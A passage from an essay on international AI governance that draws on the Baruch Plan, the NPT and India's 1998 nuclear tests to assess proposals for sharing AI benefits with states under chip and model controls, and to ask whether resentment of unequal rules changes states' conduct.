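The problem with the Baruch Plan was its sequence. Every country would have had to accept inspection and international control first, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working. No member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted all existing bombs destroyed before controls began. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to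 lock in American dominance. That suspicion was reasonable, because if the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have had bombs and the knowledge to make more, while the Soviet Union would have lost years.

The NPT's drafters asked much less of the states that could wreck the agreement. By 1968 both superpowers had large arsenals, and Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only because each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The superpowers negotiated the core of the text together, and it let them keep their arsenals. Countries kept control of their reactors and accepted international inspections instead of international ownership. Other states won additions on disarmament and peaceful use, and they could leave the treaty.

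The less equal plan therefore succeeded where the more equal one failed. This is a reason to be cautious about treating wide acceptance as proof of fairness, because the NPT satisfied the strongest states first. But the failed plan shows that a promise of eventual equality isn't enough if one side has to take most of the risk in the meantime. An AI agreement that required China to stop now and the United States to share its technology later would meet the same objection.

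### Five offers for AI

Governments can't yet use this defence for their AI controls. The United States imposed its chip rules and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models without the agreement of the countries they affected. When the Dutch or Japanese government joins the controls, it consents mostly to restricting other countries. Some restricted countries still buy and benefit from American AI, but nobody offered it to them in exchange for accepting the limits.

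Several proposals would supply a bargain:

- O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, takes the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep the means of building it from non-members.
- Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe "NPT+", in which states keep a dangerous technology from spreading and also accept norms on its use.
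- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that comply with international safeguards could import large numbers of the best AI chips.
- Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, suggests a "trusted corridor" that would let American companies legally give Indian users their newest models.
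- China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with 29 founding members, according to Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*.

| Proposal | What the restricted states give up | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Freedom to develop or deploy frontier AI without agreed safety rules | Chips, and a choice of benefits such as cheaper model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Members negotiate the standards; the United States and its allies control most of the chip supply |
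| NPT+ | The dangerous technology itself | Inducements to stay without it, and limits on how its holders use it | Mainly the states that hold the technology |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Frontier training without outside checks | Permission to import advanced chips in bulk | An international agency sets safeguards; a few supplier states enforce them |
| India–US corridor | Assurances and regulatory changes still to be negotiated | Access to the newest American models | The two governments, with the companies |
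| World AI Cooperation Organization | No technology; it is a cooperation body | Training places and help with infrastructure | China and the other members |

Chips for Peace is the fullest bargain of the five. It would require the leading states to regulate their own companies as well as foreign ones. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help shape the agreement from the start and to say what benefits would make it attractive, a larger role than they had in the first drafts of the NPT. The weak point is enforcement. O'Keefe expects influential members such as the United States to use intelligence and diplomacy to correct others. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models, but nobody could impose that penalty on the United States.

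Belfield admits that critics might accuse the Secure Chips Agreement of repeating the NPT's division of states. Unlike the NPT, the agreement would not divide states by a fixed date. Any state could qualify by meeting the safeguards, and a state that lost access could regain it. The agreement is also narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. But Belfield thinks the agency that sets the safeguards would more likely consist of American allies without China. China would then have to submit to a standard written by its rivals, much as the Soviet Union would have in 1946.

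The norms of use in NPT+ could benefit a weaker country considerably. A promise by the leading states not to use AI to attack hospitals or power grids would help Kenya even if it never built a frontier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this kind of regime the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful military technology, though they doubt it would work as well for AI as for nuclear weapons. They also consider an international monopoly of the kind discussed in 1946, and conclude that it is too early to choose.

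The Indian corridor would benefit India but wouldn't help Kenya. Chaudhuri compares it with the effort behind the India–US nuclear agreement, and it would raise the same question of whether other countries could qualify on those terms. The strongest case for it is practical, since American companies want Indian customers and India needs a legal route to models it can't yet replace.

China's organisation asks for the least and has so far offered the least. Ahmad reports a pledge of 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, which would be roughly eight places a year for each of about 130 countries. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen 2026) describes a wider package that includes infrastructure and a bid for more influence over AI governance. This is ordinary diplomacy and may benefit poorer countries, but it wouldn't justify any restriction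 because nobody has agreed to one in exchange.

### Benefits that a provider can switch off

Ahmad, writing in a Pakistani newspaper, says that the United States never shared nuclear expertise with Pakistan but "leased" it, keeping the right to end the lease. The comparison fits AI better than nuclear technology. The United States supplied two reactors at Tarapur in India and cut off their fuel after India's 1974 nuclear test, but France took over the supply and the reactors kept running. The United States could make the benefit more expensive and less certain, but it couldn't take back the power station.

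A hosted AI model gives its customers no such protection. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, note that Anthropic extended Mythos access to institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order cut foreigners off. A hospital that had built its work around the model would have kept its records and staff but lost access to the model.

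The corridor would rely most heavily on this kind of access. A written agreement with a notice period would help, though a government can break it. India's real protection is American companies' heavy investment there. Chaudhuri reports more than $30 billion from Microsoft and Google in eight months, and warns that India could make its market harder to enter. Each side could therefore hurt the other. A small country with few customers and no data centres would have only the written agreement to protect it.

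Chips already imported would keep working if suppliers stopped selling new ones, so buyers under the Secure Chips Agreement would be in a position closer to Tarapur's. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. A country that lost its supply would fall behind the frontier within a few years, but its banks and hospitals could keep running the models they had.

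That protection could disappear if governments adopted another idea on Belfield's list, building chips that allow remote enforcement. A chip that Washington can disable remotely gives the buyer hardly more security than a hosted model. The list also includes control shared among several parties. If switching off a country's chips required the agreement of states outside the supplier's alliance, the buyer would have much less to fear from a change of government in Washington.

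Training is the hardest benefit to withdraw. An engineer who has learned to build and adapt models keeps the skill after the programme ends, so China's offer, though small, is hard to take back. A country also keeps cash already paid and models it has downloaded. Benefits under Chips for Peace would vary greatly in how easily they could be withdrawn, because a country could choose cash and training or access that stops on the day it is expelled. Norms of use under NPT+ are easy to abandon in law, although governments have kept to the norm against using nuclear weapons since 1945 without a treaty that binds all of them.

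O'Keefe sees the problem from the provider's side and says benefits must be "robust to their defection", meaning that a country shouldn't be able to take the chips and model weights and then break the rules. This demand is fair when the benefit is itself dangerous. But making a benefit easier to withdraw from a country that cheats also makes it easier to withdraw from one that has done nothing wrong.

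The restricted country's side of the bargain is harder to undo. If it gives up frontier development for five years, its researchers will move abroad and its companies will build on foreign systems. It can't recover those years if the provider changes its mind. It would resemble the Soviet Union under the Baruch Plan, which would have given up time immediately in return for something another government still controlled.

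A workable bargain could treat ordinary and dangerous systems differently. The provider could keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let an independent panel decide whether a country has broken the rules before anyone cuts off its access. For everyday work, the country could receive chips without a remote off switch and copies of slightly older models that it may keep even if the bargain ends. If the provider withdrew, the country would lose the newest systems, but its hospitals could keep working with the older models.

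## Whether resentment of unequal rules changes what states do

Fair terms are hard to negotiate, so it matters whether unfair ones have consequences. Sceptics think they have very few. They believe that states seek or forgo nuclear weapons for security reasons alone, and that complaints about double standards are a pretext.

### The pretext claim

Sceptics rightly observe that Botswana, Mexico and Iran all live under the same unequal treaty, so the inequality cannot by itself explain why Iran came close to a bomb and the other two did not. Differences in their enemies and alliances might explain it. Tannenwald reports the view of conservative critics that India, Iran and North Korea would have sought the bomb whatever the nuclear powers did about disarmament. She quotes a description of the fairness complaint as "a cynical rationalization for the destabilizing pursuit of dangerous capabilities".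 India's papers from 1968 lend this some support, since they show an official recommending a complaint about disarmament that he himself doubted.

Christopher Ford has argued hardest against the belief that nonproliferation has struggled partly because the five nuclear-weapon states have not been credible about disarming. *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the “Credibility Thesis”* (Ford, 2009) calls this belief an "article of faith" among arms controllers. President Obama's promise that year to pursue a world without nuclear weapons was a rough test of it. By October 2010, in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (Ford, 2010), Ford thought the results must have been "disheartening" for the believers. In later remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he said that the success of nonproliferation depended little, if at all, on American disarmament policy. Iran and North Korea did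 face tougher sanctions after four years of what he called "pro-disarmament posturing", but he attributed this to their own provocations.

Iran and North Korea are a poor test, though, because few people expected an American promise to change their minds. The belief Ford attacks is mainly about whether other countries will help restrain these two.

Tannenwald answers the pretext claim by pointing out that states with no wish for a bomb regularly make the same complaint. Tanzania, for example, had no weapons programme to excuse, so the complaint is not always a pretext. But even sincere complaints may not change what states do. Tannenwald raises the possibility that they are "cheap talk", since the regime had lasted more than four decades despite constant grumbling.

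### Building, leaving and refusing

A resentful state can build a bomb, leave the treaty, or stay in it and refuse stricter inspections and export rules. People who argue about whether fairness matters often have different responses in mind. Building a bomb is expensive and dangerous, and leaving the treaty alarms neighbours and cuts off nuclear trade. Refusing a new inspection agreement carries little risk or expense, so one would expect resentment to lead to refusals first.

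The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf drew a similar distinction between a direct link, in which the nuclear powers' conduct prompts another state to arm, and an indirect one, in which it makes other states less willing to enforce the rules. The distinction appears in the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his summary for policymakers of the most systematic comparison of the arguments, *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012). *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* sets out every argument he could identify for and against a link between disarmament by the nuclear powers and nonproliferation by everyone else, sorted under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. It compares the reasoning behind the arguments but does not test them statistically.

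Knopf found that the arguments on each side limit the other side's without refuting them. A government that fears only its neighbour may not care how many warheads the United States has. But India's neighbour is China, one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, so concern about regional security also gives India a reason to care about disarmament. Some sceptics expect American cuts to have the opposite effect, by frightening allies into building their own bombs. Knopf's research on security guarantees suggests that this danger is manageable, because allies judge a guarantee more by their relationship with Washington and how closely it consults them than by the size of its arsenal.

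Knopf thinks resentment is the best reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. Non-nuclear states hear demands for more intrusive inspections and limits on enrichment while the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain. Psychological research shows that people react strongly to unfair treatment, and Knopf argues that governments may withhold cooperation for this reason even when they would be worse off if another state got the bomb. But he expects progress on disarmament to have only a modest effect on nonproliferation.

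### The treaty and the bomb

Statistical studies have mostly tested whether the NPT restrains its members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 such studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

All these studies face the problem that states choose whether to join the treaty. A country that never wanted a bomb has little reason to stay out, and its later restraint makes the treaty look effective. Another country may want a bomb, join under pressure from its allies, and then find that inspections make a secret programme too risky. The treaty changed only the second country's behaviour, but researchers cannot tell the two apart from the data because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide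 it.

In their 2016 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matching members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. They estimated that a country had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it.

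The CSIS review calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but expresses doubt that statistics can settle the question. Matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure, and a secret wish for the bomb is hard to measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their finding. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of them can change a result.

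The study didn't measure resentment, but if its estimate is roughly right, a treaty that many of its members call discriminatory has still held most of them back from building a bomb. Resentment has therefore rarely been strong enough to make a state build one. The estimate also counts against the view that treaties make no difference. A sceptic can answer that the NPT works through security. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* suggests the treaty could do this by reducing each state's uncertainty about what the others are doing.

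Other research supports the sceptics on acquisition. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on nuclear policy, report that Bleek and Lorber (2014) found evidence that a nuclear ally's guarantee reduces a state's incentive to build its own weapons. One would expect this if security mattered more than fairness, because a guarantee makes the state safer but leaves the treaty as unequal as before.

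### Walking out of the treaty

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and nobody can draw a statistical conclusion from one case. If resentment often drove states out, more should have left in over fifty years. Iran's debate about leaving followed two rounds of bombing, so fear would explain it at least as well as resentment.

Angry members have usually protested without leaving the treaty, as Egypt did when the promised conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction did not take place. The Egyptian delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting for the next treaty review. Its ambassador said that Egypt could not go on agreeing to outcomes that nobody implemented while others expected it to honor its own concessions.

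### Refusing stricter rules

The evidence that resentment changes conduct is strongest for refusals of this third kind. Tannenwald writes that supporters of the NPT have been reluctant to accept proposals for stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of fuel production. At one review conference, the nuclear powers failed to persuade the non-aligned states to accept enhanced inspections. A Brazilian delegate later told a preparatory meeting that members should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the two classes of state.

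James Miller, then a senior Pentagon official, made much the same point to a congressional committee in April 2010. He said some members had made clear at earlier reviews that American nuclear policy made it harder for them to accept steps such as the Additional Protocol (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR*). Miller was defending a new policy and had a reason to say that the old one had caused problems. Still, an official's admission that his own country's conduct has made others less cooperative is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic.

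Most of this evidence consists of what officials said about their reasons, and they had other reasons too. Brazil enriches uranium, so the burden of stricter rules on fuel production would fall partly on it. Tannenwald concedes that security and economic interests may explain part of the reluctance, but she points out that states call new measures unfair rather than ineffective. That is some evidence that resentment matters, although a government protecting an industry would also prefer to talk about fairness.

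A better test is whether other governments cooperate more after a nuclear power makes a concession. *Reviewing the Nuclear Posture Review* (Sagan and Vaynman, 2011) introduced case studies of reactions to the Obama administration's 2010 statement of nuclear policy. The statement reduced the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy and promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that kept their nonproliferation obligations. The studies covered nine countries, NATO and the treaty's 2010 review conference.

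Most governments in the case studies responded favourably, while those of China and India were more critical. *Lessons Learned from the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review*, the concluding article, credits the policy with helping to bring about a successful conference that year. It also finds that some other nuclear powers reduced the role of nuclear weapons in their own doctrines. This counts against Ford's view that American policy makes hardly any difference. But the researchers looked for early signs within about a year, and they could not observe how the conference would have gone without the new policy. Tannenwald attributes the conference's success largely to the deal on the Middle East. It is also much easier for governments to make a warm statement in New York than to permit more inspections.

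Survey experiments could separate resentment from other motives, because researchers can randomly choose who hears which argument. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested whether official arguments against the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and cues about what people's social groups thought, could turn 1,219 Americans against it. The study is useful on persuasion inside a nuclear power, but it does not test the effect of hypocrisy. Researchers could test that by telling a random subset of Brazilians or Egyptians in a survey about the nuclear powers' modernisation plans, then asking all the respondents whether their country should accept stricter inspections. Even a clear result would only be about voters, who seldom decide inspection policy.

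### Why India tested in 1998

India's tests are the hardest case for the sceptics, because a government that had denounced the unequal treaty for thirty years then openly armed itself. Two accounts written within months of the tests, Kampani (1998), in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence*, and Mistry (1998), in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, supply most of this sequence:

- 1988: Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi authorises usable nuclear weapons, and India has a small secret arsenal by 1990.
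- May 1995: the parties extend the NPT indefinitely.
- Winter 1995: the Congress government of Narasimha Rao authorises tests but does not carry them out.
- June to September 1996: India refuses to sign the new treaty banning all nuclear tests.
- 1997: a centre-left coalition considers testing and holds back. Its prime minister, H.D. Deve Gowda, later says he refused because of the economy.
- March 1998: a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist BJP takes office. It tests in May.

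The government justified the tests on security grounds. Prime Minister Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton cited China's nuclear weapons and its help to Pakistan. These concerns were real and largely explain why India had an arsenal, but they are much weaker as an explanation of why it tested in 1998. Kampani argues that India already had a deterrent and that its relations with China had improved enough for the army to withdraw some mountain divisions. Pakistan tested a new missile in April 1998, but the BJP had wanted to test a nuclear weapon since 1996, when it was in power for thirteen days and the scientists needed thirty to prepare. Cohen (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons and Conflict in South Asia*, adds that if security alone decided the matter, India should have tested much earlier, when its position first got worse, though he thinks Indian leaders felt less secure after 1990 because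 they had lost their Soviet partner.

Domestic politics better explains why India tested when it did. The BJP's coalition had survived a confidence vote on 28 March by 274 to 261. Its partners would not let it carry out its more divisive promises, but it could keep its promise to test. In a poll on 15 May, 91 per cent of respondents felt proud of the tests, and an unruly coalition partner stopped attacking the government for a while. The benefit didn't last. In June the BJP won 11 of 47 seats in state by-elections, only two more than it had held, and a poll in early July put support at about 60 per cent. The party may still have tested in the hope of a larger political gain.

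Officials in the nuclear and defence laboratories also wanted tests. India had planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1980 but had only about 1,800 in 1998, and Kampani argues that these organisations could recover prestige and funding through the weapons programme. Some weapon designers were close to retirement and wanted proof that their designs worked.

Of the explanations for India's nuclear tests, the desire for status is closest to the charge of nuclear apartheid. Vajpayee told parliament that being a nuclear-weapon state was "India's due, the right of one-sixth of human-kind". Kampani notes that after the tests, Indian diplomats worked harder to have this status recognized than to arrange talks with China or Pakistan, the supposed threats. Recognition also had practical uses, since many sanctions applied only to states classed as non-nuclear. Mistry reports that India soon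 stopped insisting on being called a nuclear-weapon state and concentrated on getting the restrictions lifted. Cohen rejects prestige as a complete explanation because successive Indian governments had put off testing for decades.

### What the timing can show

India built its arsenal well before 1995, so the events of 1995 and 1996 explain at most why it stopped hiding the bomb. Rao's decision suggests that those events mattered, because his Congress government, which had no Hindu nationalist programme, came close to testing within months of the treaty's extension.

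Resentment would explain the timing of India's push to test nuclear weapons, but so would a simpler motive. Once governments began to negotiate a test ban, anyone in India who wanted proven weapons had to hurry to test them. A state that did not mind the inequality, but wanted to keep its options open, would have behaved in much the same way.

India's conduct afterwards helps to separate these motives. In September 1996 it said that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". On the day of its first tests in 1998 it offered to consider accepting parts of that treaty, and by September Vajpayee had told the United Nations that India was ready to conclude talks on joining. The treaty had not changed, but India now had its test data. The offer was partly a bid to get sanctions lifted, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that inequality had been the main obstacle.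 It is more consistent with a wish to test before the ban took hold or to join the privileged group.

One minister's career offers better evidence of resentment. George Fernandes, the defence minister in 1998, said he had opposed the bomb "from Day One till the nineteenth of July, 1996", when parliament was debating the test ban treaty. Cohen attributes the change to Fernandes's anger at pressure from the five nuclear powers, and calls American policy an "accelerant". But Fernandes did not decide to test. The BJP's leaders told him of the decision and he agreed. Graham and Shaw (1998), in *Nearing a Fork in the Road*, also think that anger at the nuclear monopoly contributed to the tests, though the main reasons were domestic. Thomas Graham had led the American campaign for indefinite extension, so he had no obvious interest in finding that its result had provoked anyone. But he was also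 arguing for faster disarmament.

Unfair treatment probably contributed more to India's refusal to sign the test ban than to its decision to test nuclear weapons. India had supported the negotiations in 1994 and mostly raised technical points. After the NPT's extension it demanded a timetable for disarmament, and on 20 June 1996 it announced that it would not sign. Eight days later the negotiators added the rule that made India one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect. In July they made a concession to China on inspections but none to India on this rule. Mistry concludes that India objected mainly to the way the treaty was adopted, and that even Indians who supported the treaty resented the pressure.

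Elections that spring had also made it risky for any party to defend the treaty, so resentment was not the only reason for the refusal. Most other non-aligned states shared the complaint about disarmament but signed anyway. Mistry contrasts India with Ukraine, where nationalists also used sovereignty and security to oppose the NPT. Ukraine joined in 1994, after the nationalists had lost an election. Foreign governments had also offered it security assurances, debt relief and hundreds of millions of dollars in aid, but they made India no comparable offer.

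### What to expect from restricted states in AI

None of these studies is about AI, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Resentment has had little visible effect on nuclear policy where acting on it was expensive or risky, and more where it was not. A government that resents American AI controls can download a Chinese model or sign a contract with another provider, which costs far less than building a bomb and does not alarm neighbouring states. Resentment could therefore change conduct more often in AI than it has in nuclear policy. Chips are a partial exception, because few countries make good ones and a resentful buyer may have no other supplier.

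A resentful government could also withhold help. The United States needs other countries to stop smugglers and copy its export rules, and a future agreement on dangerous models would require them to admit inspectors. A government that thinks the rules favour American companies might do all this slowly or badly without openly refusing. The nuclear record suggests that resentment would probably show up this way before it led to any dramatic break.

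The motive will be as hard to identify as it was in India's case. The calls for Indian and European alternatives after the June 2026 order could reflect anger at discrimination, but a customer who felt no resentment would also want a second supplier after losing access without warning. One way to separate the two motives would be to compare countries that have reliable access on worse terms than others with countries that have equal terms but keep losing access. If only the second group looks for alternatives, dependable supply would do more to keep customers than equal treatment would.
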